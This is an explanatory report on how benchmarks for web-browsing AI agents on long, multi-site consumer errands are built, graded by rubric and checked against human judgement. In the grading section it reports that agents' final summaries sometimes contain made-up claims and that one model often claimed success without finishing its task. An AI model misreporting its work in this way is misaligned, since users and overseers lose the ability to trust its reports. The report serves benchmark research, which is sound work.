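# How benchmarks of web-browsing AI agents on long, multi-site consumer tasks are built, scored and checked against human judgement

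## What does it mean to test an AI agent on a long errand across several websites?

A web-browsing AI agent is a language model that operates a browser or a whole computer to carry out a user's request. The model receives a picture of the screen, clicks or types, receives the next picture, and continues until it reports that the job is finished. A benchmark is a fixed set of requests and a scoring method that researchers use to compare agents. Most early benchmarks used small jobs on a single website. Newer ones use errands that might take a person an evening and a dozen browser tabs, such as planning a trip or comparing a product across shops.

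*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 200 tasks based on people's real browsing histories, gives the full text of one such errand. A shopper wants an outfit for an evening event and needs to be able to order it in the United States. The agent has to search the clothing brand Theory's site for a green dress that is dressy enough for the event, then find matching women's shoes in size 9.5 on a shoe site. It must note the names and prices and leave both product pages open in separate tabs for the shopper to compare. The shopper may also need some custom shirts, so the agent must check whether the printing company ooShirts takes orders with no minimum quantity and how soon it ships them within the country. Finally, the agent must write a short summary of what it found. Odysseys runs on the live internet, where any purchase would be real, so its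 designers limited the tasks to browsing, searching and comparing.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 finished this errand in 74 steps. A step is one round in which the agent sees the screen and responds with one or more actions. GPT-5.4 averages about two actions per step, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 always takes one. The full record of actions, screenshots and the final answer is called a trajectory. Odysseys stops every attempt at 100 steps, a limit known as the step budget. Opus 4.6 needs roughly half an hour and $2.50 to run all 100 steps. Long trajectories are normal, since seven of the eight models that Jang and colleagues compared averaged between 64 and 87 steps per task.

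Odysseys judges each attempt against a rubric, a list of requirements written for that task. A grader marks each requirement, called a rubric item, separately as pass or fail. The outfit errand has four items, and GPT-5.4 passed them all. Other tasks have between three and twelve, with an average of 6.1.

These marks are used to calculate two scores. The averaged score is the share of a task's items that passed, averaged over all tasks. The perfect score is the share of tasks on which every item passed. The two scores can differ widely over a whole benchmark. On a benchmark of ten tasks with six items each, an agent that passes five items on every task has an averaged score of 83% but a perfect score of 0%, because it finished none of the errands. An agent that passes all six items on five tasks and four items on each of the rest has the same averaged score but a perfect score of 50%.

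### Why such an errand is hard to grade

During the outfit attempt, the shoe shop's product page came up blank because its scripts had failed. GPT-5.4 searched the page's source code for the sizes, worked out that a European 40 was a US 9.5, confirmed that the shoe was in stock and pieced together the web address for that size. Jang and colleagues report that the page never displayed, yet the attempt scored 100%. The workaround was resourceful, but the shopper had asked for two pages to look at side by side, and it is debatable whether a blank page counts as one of them.

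Even when every page loads, the errand has no answer key. Theory may sell several green dresses that would do, and "dressy enough" and "matching" are matters of taste. If ten dresses are acceptable and each goes with ten pairs of shoes, there are a hundred correct outfits. Much simpler tasks have the same problem. For *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to write down the answers to 643 web tasks and could give a stable, complete list of right answers for only 22.3%. The others asked for open-ended answers such as summaries, had too many valid answers to list, or depended on live information such as flight prices.

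Web pages also change, sometimes within a day, as products sell out or shops redesign their menus. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were either no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution. Benchmarks can avoid this problem by using frozen copies of websites. But Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, argue that such copies lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and slow loading of the real web, so agents seem more reliable on them than they are. Frozen copies also lack current stock and prices, which are what a comparison shopper needs to find out.

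The evidence of whether an agent succeeded is also spread across the whole run. The price of the dress might be visible at step 12, the shoe size at step 50, and the open tabs only at the end. Xue and colleagues report that Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, often produced more than 100 screenshots in one attempt. A grader that sees only the last screen will miss most of what happened. The agent's closing summary isn't a safe substitute, because Xue and colleagues found that these summaries can contain made-up claims. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research report that a model allowed to decide when it was done often claimed success without having finished, so they added a check that it must pass before the run can end.

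### Three ways of grading

The most exact way to check an agent's work is to have a program inspect the result. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses its own working versions of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a store management system, so its scripts can inspect the sites' contents directly. One task asks the agent to post a question about whether a person needs a car in New York. A script finds the newest post, uses its address to check that it is in the New York forum, and checks that the text contains the phrase "a car in NYC". The route the agent took doesn't affect the score. For requests that call for an answer in words, another script compares the agent's reply with a stored answer, and a language model helps where the wording can vary.

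This method works poorly for the outfit errand. Outsiders cannot query Theory's database, and a script that reads its public pages may break at the next redesign. A keyword test cannot determine whether shoes go with a dress. Somebody also has to write a check for each task, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the benchmark, as *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

A whole-trajectory grader is a language model that reviews the entire attempt and gives a single pass or fail verdict, without the need for scripted checks. He et al. gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots, and asked whether the agent had done what the user wanted. Xue et al. refined this approach in WebJudge, the grader for their Online-Mind2Web benchmark. WebJudge lists the task's key requirements and picks out the most relevant screenshots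 before it decides. It ignores the agent's final answer, which may contain made-up claims.

A single pass-or-fail verdict on a long errand hides partial progress. An agent that finds the dress and the shoes but forgets the shipping time fails, just like an agent that never opened a page. Jang and colleagues add that these verdicts become less reliable as tasks grow more complex and attempts get longer. They instead have a language model grade each rubric item separately, using the full list of actions and all the screenshots each time. The outfit errand takes four judgements. Weaker agents get some credit for partial work, and anyone who wants a strict score can still count only the tasks where every item passed.

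Xu and colleagues also use their items to diagnose failures. They tie each item to a skill the task is meant to exercise, such as dragging a map or reading a trend off a chart, so a failed item indicates what went wrong.

Item-by-item grading depends heavily on what the list includes. The Odysseys grader is instructed to ignore every requirement except the one it is grading. If no item requires the shoe page to be visible, the agent loses no points for a blank page.

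### How the tasks became long

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues described WebArena's 812 tasks as "long-horizon", though people took only 110 seconds on average to do one. Five computer science students who tried a sample of the tasks succeeded 78.24% of the time, while the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, had a success rate of 14.41%.

WebVoyager moved to the live web a year later, with short tasks on 15 popular sites. The agent had at most 15 steps per attempt and had to stay in a single tab, which would have ruled out the outfit errand. The paper's own agent succeeded on 59.1% of the tasks, and by early 2025 other developers were reporting close to 90%.

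Xue and colleagues doubted that agents had become that good. They built a simple agent that only typed a query into Google and opened one of the results, and it solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. Many of the tasks therefore hardly required the agent to use the website. Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites. The agent starts each task on a given website and is told not to use Google Search. Operator did best, completing 61% of the tasks by human judgement, while most of the other agents completed around 30%.

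That gap closed in about a year. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports a 92.8% success rate for the model on Online-Mind2Web. In November 2026, the *Browser Agent Leaderboards* run by Steel.dev, which sells browser infrastructure to agent developers, listed top scores of 99.2% on WebVoyager and 97.0% on Online-Mind2Web. The best WebArena score was 74.3%, not far below the students' score from 2023. A benchmark can no longer separate good agents from better ones once nearly every agent passes nearly every task.

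Odysseys appeared in April 2026, with tasks that begin at a Google search page and lead across several sites. GPT-5.4 earned a perfect score on 33.5% of them. Comparing that with the 92.8% exaggerates the difference, because the two figures come from different harnesses (the software that shows a model the browser and carries out its actions). Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on both benchmarks in a single harness of their own and got 86.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 60.1% on Odysseys. That 27-point drop is a better estimate of how much harder the long errands are, though the grading methods still differ.

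Some of the difficulty probably comes from changing sites, as well as from the errand's length. *GTA* (2026), which describes an automatic web task generator, reports substantially lower success on tasks that cross websites than on tasks within one. An agent can reuse what it learns about a site's menus while it stays there, but it has to learn the next site's menus from scratch. However, the cross-site tasks also required the agent to combine facts from both sites, so the extra reasoning may explain part of the drop.

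Other benchmarks have gone in the same direction. CAP, from August 2026, has 420 tasks on 108 live websites, with an average of three sites per task. In one task, a user choosing a laptop filters by budget at Best Buy, checks stock at Amazon and Target, looks for recurring complaints in the bad reviews and watches video reviews on YouTube. The best of the eight agents that Xu and colleagues tested completed 8.0% of the tasks. CAP deliberately includes awkward controls and visual material, so the low score is not due to the tasks' length alone. *OSWorld 2.0*, which tests desktop work, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. That is about fifty times as long as the average WebArena task took in 2023. OSWorld 2.0, too, scores each task at many checkpoints instead of giving a single verdict, and it reports both full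 and partial completion.

### What sets these tests apart from question-answering tests

BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, also involves long browsing, but the agent's task is to find a fact. It consists of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find and easy to check. An agent may search for an hour, but the grader only compares its final answer with the stored one. GAIA, a set of 466 questions for general AI assistants, works in a similar way. Jang and colleagues also note that agents on these tests mostly reach the web through text or programming interfaces, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can use a date picker or keep track of six open tabs.

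Mind2Web 2 has 130 long tasks that cross several sites and have answers that change over time, and its grader can open the sources that an agent cites. Xu and colleagues nevertheless class it with the tests that score only the final answer.

For the outfit errand, a grader of that kind would not check everything the shopper requested. The shopper also asked to see two pages, but an agent could pass by reporting the right dress, shoes and shipping time and then closing the browser without showing either page.

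## How are realistic long consumer tasks collected and written?

Most tasks in Odysseys started as real browsing, then were filtered, joined and rewritten in several stages. Late in the process, Jang and colleagues had a language model rewrite every task to include something a grader can look for in a screenshot, such as a page left open in a tab or an item placed in a cart. The request to leave both product pages open therefore probably came from the benchmark's designers and not from a shopper.

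### From browsing histories to short tasks

Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant ran a desktop application that read their Chrome history and used Chrome's own grouping algorithm to divide it into "journeys", sets of page visits that seem to belong to one activity. For each journey, the participant picked the page that showed the task had succeeded and noted whether they would want the task automated. They also described the task as they would to an AI tool and judged whether it was feasible. The study collected 2,380 labelled journeys.

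A language model compared the participants' labels with the web addresses in each journey and judged 71.8% of the labels inaccurate. Some participants had described what they wanted instead of what they had visited, for example "find a good laptop" for a journey that contained a single product page. Others had labelled a session with several unrelated goals, or had written something too vague to check. The model also checked whether an agent could do the task without a login or personal information, and proposed a better label. The researchers then reviewed the journeys by hand, searched the web to check whether each task was feasible, and chose between the participant's label, the model's label and one of their own. Only 696 journeys (29.2%) remained.

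"Find a good laptop" may accurately describe what a participant was trying to do, so the 71.8% figure doesn't mean that most participants were careless. A label that fits a single product page is easier to check, but it covers only part of the task.

Removing journeys that need a login also excludes much of what people do online, including using email, banking, past orders and saved addresses. Since Odysseys leaves out purchases and form submissions as well, it mostly tests the research people do before they buy. The login restriction also affects which tools the tasks use. In one task, a baseball fan wants a trip to all 30 major league stadiums written up in CryptPad, an online editor that works without an account, though most people would probably have used Google Docs.

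The sample covers only Chrome users in two countries who were willing to let researchers read their browsing history, and it omits anything they did in phone apps.

### From short tasks to long errands

Most of the surviving journeys were small tasks on one site. Jang and colleagues attribute this to Chrome's algorithm, which splits browsing into short segments. They had to join these segments to create long tasks.

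They first turned each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped the journeys into clusters by theme. They then linked clusters that were related but not nearly identical. To build a task, the program picks a cluster at random, collects three to six related ones and draws 12 to 24 journeys from them. In a single call, GPT-5.4 chooses some of these journeys, puts them in order and writes the user's request, a step-by-step plan and a rubric.

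The instructions to GPT-5.4 require all steps to serve one goal and any physical places to be in the same city or region. The task must use at least two websites, and at least 30% of its steps must depend on the result of an earlier step. This last rule is fairly weak, since a six-step errand needs only two dependent steps and the other four can be separate lookups. The outfit errand has both kinds of step, because the shoes have to match the dress but the answer about custom shirts doesn't depend on the dress.

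GPT-5.4 also scored each of its tasks for coherence, and Jang and colleagues rejected any that scored below 2 out of 5. Having a model score its own tasks against such a low threshold will not remove many. The researchers' own review was a more serious filter. They inspected every chained task, removed those that were too similar, and used no journey more than three times. This process produced 90 of the 200 tasks.

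The researchers wrote another 30 tasks themselves, starting from things they had wanted to look up. The remaining 80 came from a separate process designed to produce hard tasks. GPT-5.4 received one journey at a time and had to expand it into an errand that could take hours, treating the journey as "inspiration, not a spec". A price lookup at one New York bagel shop could become a comparison of several popular bagel shops. A check on whether Marriott has rentals in Taiwan could become a plan for a future stay there that compares all the hotel options. GPT-5.4 could change the websites, and it had to reject any journey that it could expand only by adding artificial difficulty.

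GPT-5.4 then judged the results in a second round, leaving 567 candidates, from which Jang and colleagues picked and edited the final 80. They ran this process on 2,380 journeys, the size of the collection before any filtering, so it seems that many of the seed journeys had failed the earlier review.

A language model then rewrote each task as a conversational first-person request that gives a reason for wanting the information, names websites and includes concrete details such as zip codes and price limits. It regenerated the rubric in the same pass so that it would match the request. The finished requests average 272 words. That is a lot to type to an assistant, and it means the agent rarely has to guess what the user wants.

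Every task then went through two reviews. In the first, the researchers checked that the request made sense, traced each part back to its source journey, looked for ambiguous rubric items and removed personal information. In the second, a language model with a search tool checked that the websites were accessible and the steps feasible, and a person resolved any problems it flagged.

Jang and colleagues sort the tasks into easy, medium and hard by the number of steps in the written plan and the number of website domains. These steps are larger than an agent's steps. For example, "find a hotel near the airport" counts as one. Easy tasks have at most five steps and fewer than three domains. Medium tasks have six to eight steps, or at least four domains. Hard tasks exceed both limits. Under this wording, a five-step task on exactly three domains is neither easy nor medium. On the project's website,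 Jang and colleagues allow three domains for easy tasks, which covers this case.

Under this rule, 45 tasks are easy, 46 are medium and 109 are hard. The 80 tasks that GPT-5.4 expanded from single journeys make up almost three quarters of the hard group. They strongly affect the overall result, because Opus 4.6 earned a perfect score on 97.8% of the easy tasks but only 11.0% of the hard ones.

### How much of an errand is real?

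Jang and colleagues describe the benchmark as derived from real browsing sessions, and the individual pieces of its tasks are. For example, people looked up whether a dishwasher needs an air gap, which a researcher inventing tasks at a desk would be unlikely to think of. But a language model combined most of these pieces into tasks, or expanded a small lookup into a large project. People planned the whole errand in only 30 tasks, which the researchers who designed the benchmark wrote themselves.

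Some tasks seem to be separate errands joined together. In one medium task, the user wants current lease terms for a Tesla Model 3 in Los Angeles. The agent must then search Craigslist for at least three trailers under $10,000 that the user could live in as a fallback, and find a rental on Zillow with a monthly price close to the Tesla payment. Each step uses something from the one before, so the task easily meets the 30% rule. But probably few people have this problem, and there may not be a home in Los Angeles that rents for the price of a car lease. Jang and colleagues grouped journeys by theme, not by participant, so the parts of this task may well come from different people.

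Real browsing is arguably untidy too. One of the easy tasks combines a Brussels sprouts recipe, a Dutch oven and a video about dishwashers, and someone setting up a kitchen might look for all three in one evening. An agent also needs much the same skills whether or not the story around the steps is convincing, so the artificial links between steps probably matter little for comparing two agents. They matter more for estimating what share of people's actual long errands an agent could handle, because nobody has shown that those errands have this length, structure or mix of topics. The uncut sessions in the same browsing histories would have been better evidence of what those errands are like.

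### Asking people what they would delegate

For *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to list websites they regularly use and propose realistic tasks that involve submitting information, such as ordering food, booking an appointment or applying for a job. Annotators turned each proposal into a task card with an instruction, a starting page, any files or personal details the agent would need, and the expected result. The benchmark has 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* page also lists a second version with 130 tasks.

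Odysseys avoids these kinds of tasks. Zhang and colleagues make them safe to run by blocking the final network request, which would commit the action. A person first completes each task in a browser that records everything. An annotator then identifies the final request and notes its address and required fields. When an agent later triggers a matching request, software in the browser saves a copy and stops the request before it reaches the website. Everything up to that point is real, including searches, forms and the site's defences against bots.

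The block worked on all 153 human runs and never interfered with normal browsing, but it only covers the one request that the annotator marked. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to exclude tasks with several irreversible steps, payments with no safe point to intercept, and sites that demand a phone code or an identity check. They also searched 177,687 other requests that sent data from agents to websites. Of these, 464 contained words such as "submit" or "payment", but none committed anything irreversible.

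Zhang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether the agent succeeded. They give it the instruction, the human run, the agent's run and the blocked request, if there is one. The records include video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions. The model returns a single pass or fail verdict. The agent may take a different route from the person as long as it reaches an equivalent result.

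The blocked request would not be enough by itself to confirm a purchase. In one task, the agent had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the skincare shop Soko Glam. It put both in the cart, but its run ended while it was typing the street address. The shop's software had already sent a preliminary request with the address fields empty, which triggered the block. A script that checked only for the request would have recorded a purchase.

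However, many passes depend only on the judge's reading of the run. Zhang and colleagues also allow a pass when something stops the agent at an accepted end point after it has done all the earlier steps. The success rates of their eight models correspond to about 215 passes in total, but only 111 runs triggered the block, so nearly half the passes, or more, must have come without a captured submission.

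Comparing an agent with one person's run can also make that person's choices part of the standard. A DoorDash task called for a Big Mac and one 20-piece McNuggets. The agent added a 20-piece item, and the judge counted this against it because the person had ordered two boxes of ten. That objection contradicts the instruction, though the run would have failed anyway because the agent never completed a valid checkout.

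ClawBench tasks are closer than Odysseys tasks to what people said they wanted done, but they are much shorter. The people who recorded the reference runs took a median of 266 seconds, and a typical task stays on one platform. Bot defences also affect the results. Of the 26 failed Sonnet 4.6 runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, eight had hit an anti-bot wall, and those failures may be poor evidence of how well the model shops.

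### Starting from the website or from the answer

Xu and colleagues built CAP from the features of websites. They chose 139 popular sites in 24 categories and dropped those that require a login or block automated visitors, which left 108. A browser agent explored each site and filled in a "site card" listing what people can do there, which controls are awkward to operate (such as a date-range picker), and what a visitor has to read visually (such as the trend in a chart).

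A language model then rated which categories go together. For example, academic search fits well with code hosting, because researchers often read a paper and then look for its code, but real estate does not. For each new set of tasks, the program started with the category it had used least and added three to six compatible ones. A model then proposed errands that combined functions from these categories' site cards. Eight annotators reviewed 600 proposals and kept 512. They checked that each errand met a real need and that the request did not already contain the facts the agent had to discover and carry from one site to the next. A later round of writing and review reduced the number to 420.

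Each CAP task contains an average of seven awkward actions and four pieces of visual reading, all labelled in advance. The request gives only the goal. For example, a user might want to know "what people are saying about this product", and the agent has to work out that this means opening a review panel and sorting it. To add a new website, Xu and colleagues only have to fill in one more card.

The drawback of this approach is that it starts with what websites can do and adds a user afterwards. Packing so many awkward controls into one task may also make it unlike anything people normally attempt. Twelve computer science graduate students had up to an hour for each task, and they fully completed only 10%. Xu and colleagues checked the failures and found that the students could usually perform each step but had missed one requirement in a long list. A real user would often be satisfied with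 a result that missed one requirement.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), from the shopping company Shopee, builds each task backwards from its answer. A program picks a target product from a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products and sets the requirements, such as a black colour or an average rating of at least 3.5. A language model then puts these requirements into a shopper's words but cannot change them. Du and colleagues argue that if a model wrote the criteria, its errors would end up in the answer key. Odysseys and CAP do let a model write the criteria, and rely on later checks to catch the errors. Even with the answers fixed in advance, only 662 of EComAgentBench's 921 candidate tasks passed validation.

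EComAgentBench is also more realistic than Odysseys in that the shopper doesn't mention everything at the start. Some requirements are in the opening request, others are in a customer profile that the agent has to look up, and the rest only come out if the agent asks. The shopper's replies are scripted. A question that contains one of several trigger words gets a fixed answer, so every agent faces the same shopper. However, in a sample of 651 well-aimed questions, 24 did not get the answer they should have.

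In Du and colleagues' benchmark, the agent searches the catalogue through programming tools rather than web pages, and recommends one product from one shop. They chose this design to separate shopping decisions from the difficulties of web navigation, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can compare two shops in two tabs.

### Live sites or copies

An exact answer key is much easier to maintain when the researchers control the website. Zhou and colleagues built their own sites for WebArena partly to avoid CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and partly because unpredictable changes to live sites make it unfair to compare agents tested at different times. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reuses those sites because its tasks require agents to collect large amounts of information from web pages, and the listings and review counts on a live shop would change too often for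 a stored answer to stay correct.

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) consists of copies of 11 popular services, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail and Uber, and 112 tasks written for them. All prices, stock levels and dates are fixed. The agent can book, pay and send messages freely because its actions have no effect outside the copies. In one task, the user asks the agent to message the landlord of the last place they rented in London about staying there again from 12 to 14 December.

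Each copy saves its state, such as bookings and cart contents, in the browser's storage. When the agent finishes, a program compares this state with the one from the start and checks the differences against a list of expected values, all of which must match exactly. If the user asked for information, a language model grades the written answer against a rubric. Tasks that require both a change to the site and an answer must pass both checks. The researchers can also make a site slow or cause a ride booking to fail, to see whether the agent notices. Some tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent should report that it could not do them.

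Nobody could run such tests on the real Uber, but the copies are easier to work in than the real sites. The user is always logged in, there are no CAPTCHAs, and a language model invented some of the data. The tasks are short enough that people completed 96.42% of them with a limit of three minutes each. Garg and colleagues leave tasks that span several applications for future work.

Checking stored state is also less reliable than it sounds. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how web agents cope with unreliable conditions, used REAL's tasks but chose REAL's language-model grader over its stored-state check, on the grounds that the grader was more accurate. One possible reason is that an exact match rejects acceptable results the task writer did not foresee.

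*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents 1,800 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, where the same actions always lead to the same outcome. Even on these sites, full runs can differ because the models behave somewhat randomly, according to the paper.

Deep Research Bench (Bosse et al., 2025) tests web research by giving agents a large frozen collection of real web pages to search, and reports that agents performed about as well with it as on the live web. This works when the agent only has to find and read information, but a saved page cannot add an item to a cart or show the results of a filter setting that nobody tried before the page was saved.

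Running similar tasks on a real site and its imitation is the best way to find out what the copy leaves out. *Introducing Navigator* (2025), from the AI company Yutori, describes such a comparison between Google Flights and a simulated version called Noodle Flights. The four models tested ranked in the same order on both. Their success rates were between 73.8% and 88.3% on the real site, and three to eight points lower on the copy. This is encouraging for the use of copies, and it runs against Yuan and colleagues' worry that copies make agents look better than they should. However, the comparison covers only one website, one type of task (flight search) and four models, one of which is Yutori's own. A flight-search site may also be easier to copy accurately than the dozen shops an evening-long errand could involve, which nobody has copied.

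### Keeping tasks from going stale

Benchmarks on live sites need constant upkeep, as the decay of the Mind2Web tasks showed. Fixed dates in tasks are an obvious cause. Yutori gives the example of asking whether a restaurant has a table on August 1, 2025. The answer changes from day to day until that date, and afterwards the question has no answer. Yutori also points out that people rarely ask this way and instead ask about tomorrow or next Wednesday.

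A simple remedy is to use relative dates in the task. For the 80 expanded Odysseys tasks, Jang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to prefer phrases such as "a few weeks from now" or "next season". Xu and colleagues also use relative time windows, and they accept ranges instead of exact values and allow several correct answers.

Even with relative wording, a task can still depend on when it is run. One of the easy Odysseys tasks contains no date, but it requires the agent to report the predicted snowfall from a winter forecast map for the area around Mount Holly, New Jersey, and such a map is unlikely to exist in July. A task can also stay possible but become much harder, as when "next weekend" is a public holiday and most of the hotels are full.

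A grader can also fail to notice that information is old. In another Odysseys task, the user wanted the next three classes at a yoga studio in Fresno, California. The studio's website didn't load, so Opus 4.6 took the schedule from a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The copy dated from June 2024, around two years earlier. Jang and colleagues present the use of the archive as a sophisticated workaround, and the run scored 100%, but the classes might no longer have been running at those times.

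Yutori and the company Halluminate developed a more thorough solution for Navi-Bench. Each task is stored as a template, and a program fills in the dates when the test begins. If the user wants a table "next Wednesday", the program works out the date and sets the success criteria to match. As the agent works, a short script reads the selected date, time and party size from the page and compares them with the target. Yutori justifies this approach by arguing that it is easier to check whether an agent has reached the right page than to get there. The script only has to work on one website, whereas the agent has to handle all of them.

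The first version has 100 tasks on five live sites, including OpenTable, Craigslist and Google Flights. Each site needs its own checker, which somebody has to repair when the site is redesigned. This would be difficult for a task that lets the agent use any shoe shop.

The checks in the task files on the *navi bench* dataset page can be narrow. In one task, the user wants two-bedroom apartments in Hell's Kitchen, New York, for under $4,800 a month, with a summary of the listings. The file lists four web addresses that count as the correct search page but has no criterion for the summary. Tasks can also become outdated. A Craigslist task still includes the instruction to focus on listings posted after August 16, 2025, which excludes fewer listings as time passes.

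Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) describes a second version with more shopping and housing sites, including Zillow and the clothing brand Gymshark. For some shops, the checker can read the cart directly from Shopify, the software that runs the store. This avoids many of the problems caused by page redesigns but requires access that outside researchers normally don't have.

The remaining option is to keep checking the tasks and record what was true at the time. Xu and colleagues left only about a week between preparing a CAP task and running agents on it. They also publish each task's annotation time in the public part of the benchmark, with archived pages where they have them. Zhang and colleagues keep the complete human and agent runs for ClawBench, so others can review an old verdict after the website has changed.

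Neither measure makes an old score comparable with a new one. If the maintainers replace the broken tasks, later agents take a different test, and if they don't, later agents lose points for products that no longer exist. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the date of the run with any CAP score.

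## How is a rubric item written, and how can it go wrong?

Each Odysseys rubric item has a requirement, which states one thing the agent has to achieve, and a verification note, which describes how a grader can check it. The 200 tasks have 1,225 items in total. In the errand with the Brussels sprouts and the Dutch oven, one item requires the agent to confirm on Le Creuset's product page whether the 5.5-quart size comes in light green. An agent can pass this item even if Le Creuset doesn't sell that combination, because the user only wanted to find out. If the item had required a light green 5.5-quart pot, every agent would fail once the colour sold out.

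A grader can only pass or fail an item, and there is some evidence for leaving out a middle mark. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, agreement between human and model graders was about 20 percentage points higher with two marks than with three. Much of that gain may come from having fewer options, since two graders who picked marks at random would agree half the time with two marks and a third of the time with three, a difference of 17 points.

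Jang and colleagues give their most detailed writing rules in their instructions to GPT-5.4, which expanded single journeys into 80 hard tasks. Every item must trace to something the user explicitly requested. Quantities must match the request exactly, so "ten surgeons" cannot become "at least eight". GPT-5.4 may not add hidden deliverables, websites, tab counts, fields or demands for evidence. The rubric must check both the substance of the result and evidence in the browser, such as a page left open. Each of these rubrics has five to seven items, with weights that add up to exactly 1. The researchers also reviewed every item in all 200 tasks for correctness and relevance.

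Jang and colleagues describe a requirement as "a single verifiable checkpoint", but some requirements cover many facts. One item in the baseball task requires an itinerary with an official game date and a matchup for each of the 30 stadiums. Those 60 facts are scored as a single pass or fail, so an agent that covers 29 stadiums gets the same mark as one that covers none.

Rubric items can also leave out part of the request. In another task, a user who is thinking of switching to a Chromebook wants several facts about software and asks the agent to leave four web pages open. The task's seven requirements cover the facts, the link to one of the pages and a combined final answer, but not leaving the pages open. Unless the verification notes add this check, an agent could close every tab and still score 100%.

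### A worked example

In one Odysseys task, a patient who may need knee surgery wants a shortlist of the best knee surgeons in New York City. The agent must create a spreadsheet called "Top ACL Surgeons NYC" (the ACL is a ligament in the knee) with exactly 10 surgeons. Each surgeon's official profile must clearly mention ACL reconstruction, meniscus repair or a closely related procedure. Each row needs the surgeon's name, affiliation and specialty focus, a note on where the profile mentions the procedure, and a link. The patient also wants all the profiles open in tabs and a short summary of which institutions appear most often.

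GPT-5.4 passed all six items of the benchmark's rubric in 93 steps. The six-item rubric below is an illustrative draft, not the benchmark's own, and two of its items are deliberately bad.

| Requirement | How to verify it |
|---|---|
| The spreadsheet has the title "Top ACL Surgeons NYC" and lists exactly 10 surgeons. | A screenshot shows the title and ten rows with ten different names. |
| The surgeons are among the best in New York City. | The surgeons seem to have good reputations. |
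| Every row has a name, an affiliation, a specialty focus, a note on where the profile mentions the procedure, and a link. | Screenshots show all five entries in every row. |
| Every row has the surgeon's phone number and the insurance they accept. | Screenshots show both entries in every row. |
| The profile of every listed surgeon is open in its own tab at the end. | The action history shows the agent opening each profile and never closing it, and the last screenshots show the tabs. |
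| A short summary names the institutions that appear most often. | The summary matches a count of the affiliations in the spreadsheet. |

The item about "the best" surgeons comes from the request, but two graders could disagree about any name on the list. The patient's own rule about profiles is easier to check. A better requirement would be "Every listed surgeon works in New York City and has an official profile that mentions ACL reconstruction, meniscus repair or a closely related knee procedure." The verification note could require the grader to find a screenshot of each profile that shows this wording, and not to accept a search result instead. This item doesn't measure how good the surgeons are, so ten mediocre ones would pass. A checkable item could measure quality only if the patient said what "best" means.

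The item on phone numbers and insurance details should go because this patient didn't ask for them, useful as they would be. The draft also only checks that the affiliation column has entries, so an agent could list a surgeon under the wrong hospital and still pass every other item. A replacement could read, "The affiliation and link in every row match the surgeon's official profile." The grader would compare each row with the screenshot of that profile.

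### Common faults and their fixes

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the rubric faults they found while building the Universal Verifier, an automated grader for web tasks. A language model writes its rubrics. The researchers estimate that better rubric design produced about half the improvement in the grader's agreement with people.

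They call a requirement like the phone numbers a phantom criterion, one that the user never stated and the task doesn't need. In one of their examples, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite, and songs on Spotify by any of the performers. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent earned 5 of 9 points, well below the pass mark of 80%. Without the three phantom criteria, it earned 5 of 6 points and passed. Even the improved rubric requires three to five song titles per artist, a number that doesn't appear in the request and that the Odysseys rule on quantities would forbid.

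In another example, about a hotel in Jakarta and the nearest coffee shop, the score rose from 2 out of 8 under the old rubric to 9 out of 9 under the new one. Removing the two phantom criteria explains only part of that rise, since it would leave a score of 2 out of 4. The rest came from the hotel search, which went from no points to full marks. Rosset and colleagues chose these examples from successful attempts, so the examples don't show how often phantom criteria lead to a wrong verdict.

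A requirement can also test something that is only close to what the user wanted. For instance, if the user wants to know how many people work remotely, the number of remote job postings is the wrong thing to check.

The next fault is the cascading error, where a single mistake costs the agent several items. Suppose a user wants to stay in the neighbourhood nearest to a conference centre. The rubric has five items worth one point each:

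- the correct neighbourhood
- a hotel there
- the hotel's price per night
- a restaurant there
- the walking time from the hotel to the restaurant

An agent might pick the wrong neighbourhood at the start and do everything else correctly. If the grader requires the correct neighbourhood for every later item, the agent scores 0 out of 5, the same as an agent that never opened a page. If the grader deducts a point for the mistake only once, the agent scores 4 out of 5.

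Rosset and colleagues penalize a mistake only once, even when it affects later criteria. Their grader judges each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had at that point. One of their tasks was to list the members of two boy bands, Nsync and the Backstreet Boys, and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick's name is one letter longer. It lost points for choosing the wrong person but not for reporting that person's net worth.

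Careful wording can prevent some cascades. In the surgeon rubric, the tab item covers "every listed surgeon". If it required 10 open profiles instead, an agent that stopped at nine surgeons would fail both that item and the one about the length of the list. The Chromebook rubric has this weakness because its last item requires all the requested information together in the final answer. An agent that leaves out one fact will probably fail two items.

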